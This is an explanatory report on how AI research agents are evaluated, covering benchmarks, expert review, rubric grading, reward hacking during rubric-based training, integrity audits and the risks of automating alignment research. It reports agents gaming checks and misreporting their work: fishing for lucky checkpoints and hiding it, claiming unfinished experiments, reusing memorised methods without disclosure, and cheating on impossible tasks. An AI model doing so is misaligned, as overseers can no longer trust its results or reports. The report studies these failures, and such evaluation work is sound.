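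The agents were better at proposing good experiments than at picking the best ones. The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents also forecast outcomes better than a simple base rate, so predicting what an experiment will show may be easier for them than judging whether it is worth running. Two of the three auditors were models that also took part in the study, so human experts might have chosen different favourites.

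### What the count leaves out

A reviewer's judgment of a piece of work sometimes differs from a count because the count leaves out something the reviewer cares about. The clearest examples come from software, where automated tests can check whether code works, but maintainers also need to read and extend it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in full, none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't do its main job properly.

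These faults were often small. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix the code that passed the automated tests, a third of the time the average task had originally taken. So the code that passed was useful, but it was further from finished than the test results suggested.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with the projects' own maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written or ignored a project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

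METR doesn't treat the rejections as showing a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The result is a reason not to read a benchmark score as the share of real problems an agent can solve.

A more recent comparison had a similar result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capabilities.

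A count can also mislead when the agent sets the pass mark. In Kanke's study, each agent decided in advance what result would count as a success. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

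GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests and passed them in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Yet Astra and Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers judged both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. Ranking the models by pass rate would have favoured those with safer ideas and easier tests.

### Claims and results in InnovationEval

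InnovationEval, which tested whether agents could match a human innovation in model training, shows how much checking a promising score may need. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, as the innovation to match. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

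On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable's method brought no improvement.

The agents' own papers gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its paper mentioned them only in passing. Sol's paper didn't mention them. Both papers also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect and that much of the thinking came from earlier work. The papers contained few false statements, but someone who read only them would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

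Agents that seemed to know the answer still didn't solve the task. The newer GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised details of SDPO from its training data. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the paper and tried to implement the technique, but gave up after several failed experiments. So the agents scored low partly because they had trouble carrying out a good idea, not only because they lacked ideas.

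The gap between 15% here and Sol's 92% of the experts' score on TasteVal is partly due to the choice of human comparison. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 hours of processor time as the models, whereas SDPO is a published success that many researchers with the same budget might not have matched either. Owen and Bye's result is good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably produce innovations of that quality, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

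### When the judges are wrong

METR also checked its maintainers by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Before this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate, and afterwards it was 24.2 points below. So about three tenths of the original gap could come from the maintainers being strict or inconsistent. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones, so inconsistency alone can't explain the gap.

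The adjustment may still be too small, because the maintainers could have recognised some of the human changes, which would make 68% too high. If the true figure were 60%, the gap would be about 20 points. Many of the disagreements were also about finishing touches, since the maintainers thought about 85% of the human changes were at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable.

Experts can be wrong about proposals too, because they have to guess how the experiments will turn out. Kanke cites a study in which expert researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. The reviewers may have judged the written proposals sensibly, but their ratings didn't predict which ideas would produce better research.

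It is harder to say whether the judges were wrong in SnyderBench. The PhD candidates didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a research question in politics is a meaningful target at all. Their other suggestion, that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, seems a weak explanation for these results because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal. Random grades would have given the models about half the wins, so the graders, or at least the AI ones, probably shared some preference for Snyder's questions. Nobody knows whether that preference matches what would be useful to study.

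The count can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This seems to have mattered little in METR's comparison. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 coding problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

### Finding the cause

Disagreements between counts and experts are easiest to explain when both cover the same work, as in METR's studies. TASTE and TasteVal have no work in common. One way to connect them would be to ask experts and models which of two experiments did better, using pairs from TasteVal's records, where the results are already known. If the models chose badly, their success on TasteVal would have to come mainly from learning as they went. If they chose well, their trouble with TASTE would have to come from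 something else, perhaps difficulty judging how much a project matters.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation would allow. This suggests real foresight, but without predictions from the human experts, we can't tell whether the models' foresight is better than theirs.

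To find out whether a count has left something out, an evaluator can ask reviewers for specific reasons and turn them into further tests. If maintainers reject code because of its formatting, the evaluator can add an automatic formatting check and see how much of the disagreement goes away. Owen and Bye did something similar when they compared methods after equal training time. This approach won't work for a complaint that nobody can turn into a rule, such as that a question is dull.

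Reviewers need to be tested on work of known quality. METR's human-written changes show how often its maintainers rejected acceptable code, but a full check would also include code with planted faults, to measure how often they accept bad code. For research, an evaluator could use old proposals whose experiments later succeeded or failed, as long as the reviewers didn't know the outcomes.

The most likely main reason TASTE and TasteVal give different results is that they test different abilities. Noisy answers can't easily account for Opus 5's 51% on TASTE, because other researchers agreed with those answers an estimated 77% of the time, and a model that shared the researchers' common taste should have scored close to that. The researchers could all share the same mistaken preferences. The only way to find out would be to carry out the proposals, though someone would still have to decide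 which results were worth having.

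## Designs that combine counts with expert judgement

An expert can turn part of a judgement into a count by listing, before the agent starts, the conditions a successful result must meet. A machine can then check each condition, so the expert doesn't have to read every paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 15 open scientific problems.

### Fifteen open problems

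Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some follow-ups aim to beat an existing method on a known measure. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. These have no single score to raise, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

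The scientists also described what they would require of a good follow-up. Claude Opus 5 expanded their answers into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists corrected these line by line, making 112 edits. Some edits replaced a vague standard with a number. One draft called for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the best outcome required the new method to match the old methods' final accuracy with at most half as many measurements on at least four of the five.

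Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full task description, which included every condition in the rubrics. It had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review and improve its own work, for up to five rounds.

GPT-6 Astra, working as a grading agent with access to the paper, code and logs, answered each rubric item separately. The items belong to three checks:

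- Integrity: the work is honest. For example, the numbers in the paper match the logs.
- Completeness: the agent handed in everything required, such as training logs and a plan dated before the evaluation.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

The score on each check is the share of its items that the submission passes:

p = items passed / items in the check

A submission is valid only if it passes every item on all three checks. GPT-6 Astra graded each item four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of them.

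### No valid submissions

Nine agents attempted every problem, which produced 135 submissions. None was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Check | Passed every item | Passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

Of the 21 submissions that passed the integrity check, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. No submission from the other six agents passed. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't done.

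Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments at two sizes but scheduled some of them at only one. It then checked completion against the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never run.

The zero in the headline result is less informative about the science than it seems, because a missing file counts as heavily as a wrong result, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. Only 83 missed the scientific targets, but at least 31 of the other 52 failed the integrity check, so their apparent successes may not be real.

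### How far the grader agreed with the scientists

To test the grader, the researchers gave the original authors three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These authors said whether each follow-up met its goal, listed its main weaknesses and compared its quality with that of their own work. The researchers split these answers into separate criticisms and checked whether each one appeared in the rubrics.

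| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Main weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The rubrics did very well on the question they were written for. But on quality and impact, the grader agreed with the scientist's verdict on only 35 of the 73 criticisms, including those missing from the rubrics.

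This comparison starts from what the scientists wrote, so it reveals little about how often the grader fails an item that a scientist would have passed. When every item must pass, a grader with an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each item would reject a flawless 60-item submission 45% of the time. Repeated grading removes some random errors but not the ones a grader makes every time.

Repeated gradings of 52 submissions show how much a single item can affect the overall grade. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, even though Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items.

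GPT-6 Astra was also the highest-scoring agent, and the scientists read none of its papers. It may have favoured its own work, as two of the three agents Zhang and colleagues tested seemed to, although that wasn't enough to produce a valid submission.

### What a fixed standard leaves out

Fixing the standard in advance stops a scientist from raising it after seeing the paper, or from marking the paper down for an unfamiliar approach. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade the finished papers without a list of conditions agreed beforehand, so they could object to anything they noticed.

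Some objections only occur to people as they read. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another noticed that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The grader had given that paper high marks on both relevant items because it compared its method with earlier ones at length. Lee and colleagues suggest turning such criticisms into new rubric items, which should help with the second complaint more than the first.

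An unexpected discovery also earns no credit under a fixed standard. The agent in the Personas run found something its reviewer thought potentially significant, but no rubric written beforehand would have included it.

Nobody has done these follow-ups before, so some of the targets may be impossible to reach. If an agent carefully showed that no method of the required kind can halve the number of measurements, its paper would be useful but would probably fail the sufficiency check. Lee and colleagues say they object to agents that give up on a goal, not to negative findings, but an item that records only whether the agent hit the target can't distinguish between the two.

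Showing the conditions to the agent is fair, especially when they include paperwork that it could not have guessed. But it also lets the agent write for the grader, for example by adding a paragraph on motivation because one item concerns it. The agents here failed so often that this can't have helped them much. An agent trained on rubrics, though, would get thousands of attempts to learn what satisfies the grader.

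### Rubrics as training rewards

Experts can't write rubrics fast enough for training. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 tasks for agents that write reports from web research, took more than 2,800 hours of human work to build, or about 28 hours per task. At the same rate, rubrics for the 6,872 machine learning problems in one recent training set would take over 190,000 hours.

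That training set comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a language model to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan with a rubric that the planner never saw. Longer plans tend to satisfy more items, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

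Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans that a model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would have produced better research.

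In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent called Faraday for complete pieces of work. Faraday had an hour to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original, and it directed a much larger coding model to write the programs. The hidden rubric covered scientific integrity as well as the result, and the grader could inspect and rerun the code. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, according to the same grader.

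The researchers also read the runs in which Faraday had the largest lead. In these, Faraday had often built the mechanism that the original experiment tested, while its rivals had written the expected outcome into the code. Although these were Faraday's best runs, they suggest that an agent can learn some of the substance of research from a rubric.

In other experiments, agents learned to satisfy the rubric items while their answers got worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, and distinguished two causes. The grader may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

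The first problem depended heavily on the grader. The researchers looked at items that a model had just started to pass and counted a pass as false if three stronger models all rejected it. On medical questions, the share of false passes rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

Using a strong grader didn't solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

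In most rubrics the score is a weighted sum, so easy items can make up for missing a vital one. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, one of them vital. An answer that misses only the vital item scores 0.9, while one that includes it but misses two minor items scores 0.8. Grouping the items can reverse this ranking. Suppose the vital item and five others form one group, the remaining four form a second, and a group earns credit only if all its items hold. The first answer then scores 0.4, and the second scores 0.6 if both its misses are in the second group.

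*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of grouping on medical advice:

| Model | Score on detailed rubrics like those used in training | Score on doctors' criteria withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped items | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on a weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt. The grouped version, which also cancelled a group's credit for a serious fault such as delaying urgent care, recovered part of the loss but still did worse on the doctors' criteria than the untrained model. An AI model did the scoring in all three cases.

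These results support the all-items rule in *Into the Unknown*, because under that rule an agent can't make up for a false claim with good presentation. But the rule would currently be almost useless as a training reward. All 135 submissions would have scored zero, and training can't reinforce the better attempts if every attempt gets the same reward. Scoring items in groups is a compromise between strictness and a usable training reward.

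Researchers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of items at every training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

The danger may be smaller for research agents than in the studies of medical answers, because research agents produce code and logs that a grader can check. But a research paper has at least as much room for extra claims and impressive detail as a medical answer. Even Goel's plans began to fill up with unnecessary detail late in training.

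### Letting a count choose the finalists

A simpler combination is to rank everything by a count and have experts read only the top-ranked items. For the August study, if experts spent two hours on each method and read the top three per failure, reviewing all ten failures would cost $9,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $480,300 for reading every method.

Falck and colleagues showed experts 41 of Faraday's runs in which the AI grader had given it a clear lead. The experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 cases, while random choice among the three would have produced about 14. The experts therefore mostly agreed with the grader on these runs, though the researchers note that this doesn't show what experts would think of Faraday's work on average.

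The weakness is that nobody looks at the entries the count rejects. On tasks chosen because two versions of the AI grader disagreed, the grader's ranking and an expert's had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the same order. Two experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.30, or about 65% of pairs. A grader that disagrees with experts this often will leave good work out of the final. Adding a few randomly chosen entries to the finalists would at least show the experts how much they are missing.

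Submissions that game the score are likely to be among the finalists, since gaming is meant to raise the score. Experts who read only the finalists therefore need time to examine the code as well as compare the papers.

### Checking integrity before the score

Another design is to reject untrustworthy work before judging its quality. The August study partly did this with hidden tests and frozen descriptions of each method, and the reviewers in ResearchArena could read the code and logs.

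*MechEvalAgent*, a 2025 project on research into the inner workings of language models, checks whether an agent's plan, code and conclusions agree. A fresh session of the same model then tries to repeat the experiment without seeing the report. The project found that some agents claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see whether it matters) when their code had not run any. The 936 agents that Maier describes recorded which output file each of the 1.92 million figures in their studies came from.

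These checks show whether a paper accurately reports what happened, but not whether the experiment was sound or worth doing. If a program looks up the answers, its logs will still match the paper, and the check will miss the problem unless it also covers what the program does.

A strict integrity check may also reject a good idea because of one misreported number. A laboratory could avoid this by returning the work for correction, as a journal would. But an agent that learns which item it failed may fix only that item, so the second check should include some new items.

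### Auditing a sample

Experts can also check a sample of the automatic verdicts. How they choose the sample depends on what they want to find out.

The August study's monitor identified 39 cases of attempted cheating among 1,601 methods. Suppose there had been no monitor, and experts had instead read 50 methods chosen at random. The probability of missing all 39 is:

(1,562 / 1,601) × (1,561 / 1,600) × … × (1,513 / 1,552) ≈ 0.29

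Even experts who recognised every cheat they read would find no cheats about 29% of the time. If they recognised only half, they would find none about 54% of the time. Reducing the 29% chance of finding none to 5% would mean reading about 120 methods, which would cost $36,000 at two hours each.

But only one of the 39 cases had reached the top three on its leaderboard, where it might have affected the reported results. A random sample of 50 methods would include that one about 3% of the time. Reading the top three on all ten leaderboards would always include it, and would mean reading only 30 methods. Checking the top-ranked work therefore protects the results people will use much better than random reading does.

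Random reading is still the way to find out how common cheating is. Experts could read the 30 top methods and a random 70 of the other 1,571. Each cheat in the random sample would then stand for about 22 methods:

estimated cheats = cheats at the top + (1,571 / 70) × cheats in the random sample

One cheat at the top and two in the sample would give an estimate of about 46 cheats. The estimate is rough, because finding one or three in the sample instead would change it to 23 or 68.

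*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that people can audit some cases more often than others without biasing the average, as long as they set each case's chance of being audited beforehand and correct for those chances afterwards. This works even if the model used to fill in the unaudited cases is wrong, but the experts' verdicts still have to be right. The paper recommends random human audits over a panel of AI judges when there is money for them.

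Audits that target likely errors should be analysed separately from broader ones, because the error rate on hard cases alone would make an AI judge look worse than it is. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on treating a type of throat cancer, doctors did a targeted audit of 548 grading decisions, drawn partly from cases where AI judges disagreed. The researchers analysed it separately from a broader audit of 1,013 decisions because the two contained different mixtures of answers.

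A random audit can be reassuring when the criteria are clear. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans, where people checked a random 20% of the automatic verdicts (272) and agreed with 96%. None of the 11 disagreements changed a supported claim to an unsupported one or the reverse. Even with no such reversals in 272 checks, the true rate of reversals could be about 1%.

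Human auditors and AI graders disagree more on criteria that require judgement. When people audited AI grades for 100 answers in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they agreed with about 91% of the verdicts by weight. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity, and seldom about hard facts. Auditors with little time should probably spend more of it on those three criteria.

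### Testing whether the count still works

A count can stop tracking quality during training even if every audited verdict follows the rubric, so it needs periodic comparison with an independent judgement. *Rubric Dropout* makes this comparison every 20 training steps, using a stronger AI judge from a different developer. It records the share of items that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects.

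Goel and colleagues used a similar comparison to decide when to stop training. Their model's own grades kept rising throughout, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. The researchers went back to the version from step 100. They point out that a company training the most capable model would have no stronger model to compare against and would need human experts instead.

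Doing that often would be expensive. Their own expert study, which they ran only once, at the end, took 225 hours. At $150 an hour, each repeat would cost $33,750. Even repeated studies might miss a gradual decline. Suppose experts prefer the higher-scoring of two plans 70% of the time at first and 55% later. With 100 independent comparisons at each stage, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 15-point drop would be barely detectable.

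An AI judge fitted to expert verdicts could run these checks more cheaply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes adjusting such a judge until it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving. The experts' standards stay fixed during the adjustment so that nobody redefines quality to suit the judge. The final test needs expert verdicts that were not used to adjust the judge. The standards will need revising when experts notice a new kind of failure. The laboratory will then have to regrade some older work to tell whether its agents have improved or only the standards have changed.

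## What changes when agents know more than their reviewers

Audits, rubrics and final expert reviews all rely on someone who can recognise bad work after a close look. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that for some alignment research nobody will be able to do this, and that the result could be catastrophic even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

In a leading proposal for aligning AI systems far more capable than people, a laboratory first confirms that its current agents are not scheming. Those agents then help gather evidence about whether the next, slightly more capable model is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the laboratory deploys that model, which helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research each time.

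Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the risk that this plan produces research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. The laboratory would then deploy a dangerous model, believing it was safe. The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then the laboratory would at least know that it had failed.

### Tasks that people misjudge

Hard-to-supervise tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically wrong, so asking more reviewers doesn't help. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so a poll of experts would have endorsed it.

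A safety assessment involves several tasks like this. One is deciding what a measurement implies about the property that matters. For example, if agents have made a small model less deceptive on five benchmarks, someone has to judge how much that result implies about a larger model that can tell when it is being tested. Other tasks are combining the results of many studies that could all be wrong for the same reason, and deciding which lines of research deserve more money.

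### Why the errors would be harder to find

People make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes in automated research would be harder to catch.

Training on human feedback pushes agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, and this pressure is stronger than any that human researchers face. The errors that remain in the agents' work are therefore mostly ones that reviewers miss.

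If an agent's flaws become harder for reviewers to see, this can cancel out a large improvement in its research. Suppose half of an agent's papers are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Of 100 papers, they approve 45 sound and 10 flawed, so 18% of the approved papers are flawed. After more training, 80 of the 100 papers are sound, but the flaws in the other 20 are so hard to see that reviewers approve 90% of those as well. They now approve 72 sound papers and 18 flawed ones, so 20% of the approved papers are flawed. That is the same share as before review, because reviewers approve sound and flawed papers at the same rate.

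Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. A subtler leak would be harder to notice, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook.

Agents that share weights and training data tend to overlook the same things, much as AI reviewers already repeat one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers do.

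More research means more errors in total and less time to check each paper. It also means more hidden connections between papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while 1,000 form 499,500.

A method for aligning a very capable system may depend on concepts that no person has, or on rules of thumb that an agent learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers could then miss an error in the argument for the method, however long they studied it.

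The evidence for these five reasons is uneven. The volume is already visible, and there is some evidence that models share mistakes and learn to please their graders. Arguments beyond human understanding are still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' findings that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, so their argument depends on what happens as tasks get harder to check.

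### Why counting does not avoid the problem

Relying less on reviewers and more on countable outcomes would still require human judgement. A person chose PGR as the measure of success in the April weak-to-strong study, and a person has to decide what a PGR of 0.97 with two small models implies about supervising a model that is more capable than people. If human judgement on that question is systematically wrong, a more precise PGR won't correct it.

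People still make most of these choices. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make more of them and to invent metrics, while people become more like a funding body judging the results of a grant. A flaw in a metric does more damage than a flaw in a paper, because it affects all the research that tries to improve scores on that metric. For example, an agent might propose measuring honesty by how often a model admits a mistake when asked. A model that never volunteers its mistakes could get a perfect score, and 100 later projects might make models better only at admitting mistakes when asked.

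### Ten papers and one assumption

Even flawless papers can lead to the wrong conclusion if whoever combines them overlooks a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same framework for understanding how agents behave.

To put numbers on this, suppose a laboratory starts by thinking that the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each paper, taken alone, halves the odds of danger. If the papers are independent, the odds after ten of them are:

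(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

That is a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten papers rest entirely on one shared assumption, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds of danger fall only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Say that after reading the papers, the laboratory still sees a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the chance of danger is still 50%. If the assumption is true, the papers are independent and the chance is 0.1%. The overall probability of danger is then:

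0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

Another 100 papers based on the same assumption could not bring the probability of danger below 5%. But if testing the assumption cut the doubt about it from 10% to 2%, that probability would fall to about 1%. Ten more agents would therefore be much more useful looking for a way to break the assumption than producing more studies that rely on it.

This requires someone to notice the assumption, which may be difficult. Some connections don't show up when people compare papers two at a time. For example, if you toss two coins and record a third result as heads when they match and tails otherwise, any two of the three results look unrelated, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

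A laboratory could simplify the connections by asking an agent to select a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection. Engineers who make safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. That seems worth copying, although such a network can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

### Claims that nobody can safely test

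In most research, people can eventually test an idea by trying it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why this may not be possible for some alignment claims. The more directly a test measures what people care about, the more dangerous it can be. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing the drug in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body.

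Research on making AI more capable falls between these extremes and has fairly good tests. Perhaps nobody can tell whether an idea for a new training method is good, but if it is, benchmark scores should eventually go up. Even a vague task such as writing a good document about company culture could be judged by its effect on profit. A failure costs the company money and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, but the company can learn from it and try again. Griffin claims only that measuring the improvement is safe, not that more capable AI is.

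Testing an alignment method for a very powerful system directly would mean deploying the system and seeing whether it caused a catastrophe. Safer tests may not be trustworthy, especially if they reward research for looking good to human reviewers. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend heavily on whether people can find tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

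Researchers can already test claims about many of today's failures. Chen and colleagues could let agents try 1,601 methods because a small model that gives in to jailbreaks does little harm in a laboratory. The untestable claims are about how a much more capable model would behave if it had a real chance to do serious damage. Results from small models are some evidence about that, but people may misjudge how much.

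If capability research can use direct tests and alignment research can't, agents will probably speed up capability research more. Griffin warns that automated alignment could then fail even if the problem is solvable, because the solution would arrive too late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a possible early sign of this uneven speedup. The three measures on which it found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

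### Reasons for more optimism

A reviewer may be able to judge an agent that knows considerably more than they do, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. The same can be true of research. In the shadow evaluations, an agent spent more than 100 hours arguing that a certain kind of detector could not exist, and Nguyen could point out the flaw in the argument after reading the paper.

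But Nguyen needed only one flaw to reject the paper. Approving a safety assessment is much harder, because the reviewer has to be confident that it has no serious flaws. The advantage of checking is greatest when the agent hands over something a reader can test directly, such as a pair of factors or a program, and smaller when it hands over a long argument about what the evidence implies. Bowkis and colleagues mention AI-written proofs that were compelling but false, even though mathematics has clearer standards than most fields.

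Science has also recovered from many mistakes without reliable judges. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity made physicists give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated attempts have corrected many errors, although this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. An optimist could add that AI models improve in steps, so developers can learn from one model's failures before building the next. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because many of them write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive.

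This is a good reason to expect steady progress on the failures of current models. It works only as long as people can recover from each mistake, though, and small risks add up over many generations. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Some of those mistakes might be harmless, or later research might expose them in time. Nobody knows how capable agents would have to be before a mistake became unrecoverable, and optimists and pessimists probably disagree most about this.

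People will still be able to check many useful tasks. They can confirm that a training script runs faster or that the numbers in a paper match its logs, however clever the agent was. Human researchers working without agents would have many of the same blind spots and produce much less. Bowkis and colleagues also say that the problem of combining evidence depends on how many pieces there are. It would not arise if one experiment could settle whether a model was scheming.

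### Measuring models that outgrow the tests

Many counts also use human performance as a yardstick, which becomes a problem when agents are very capable. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

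One difficulty is that models can fail too few test tasks to show precisely how capable they are. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them might manage only slightly harder tasks or much harder ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

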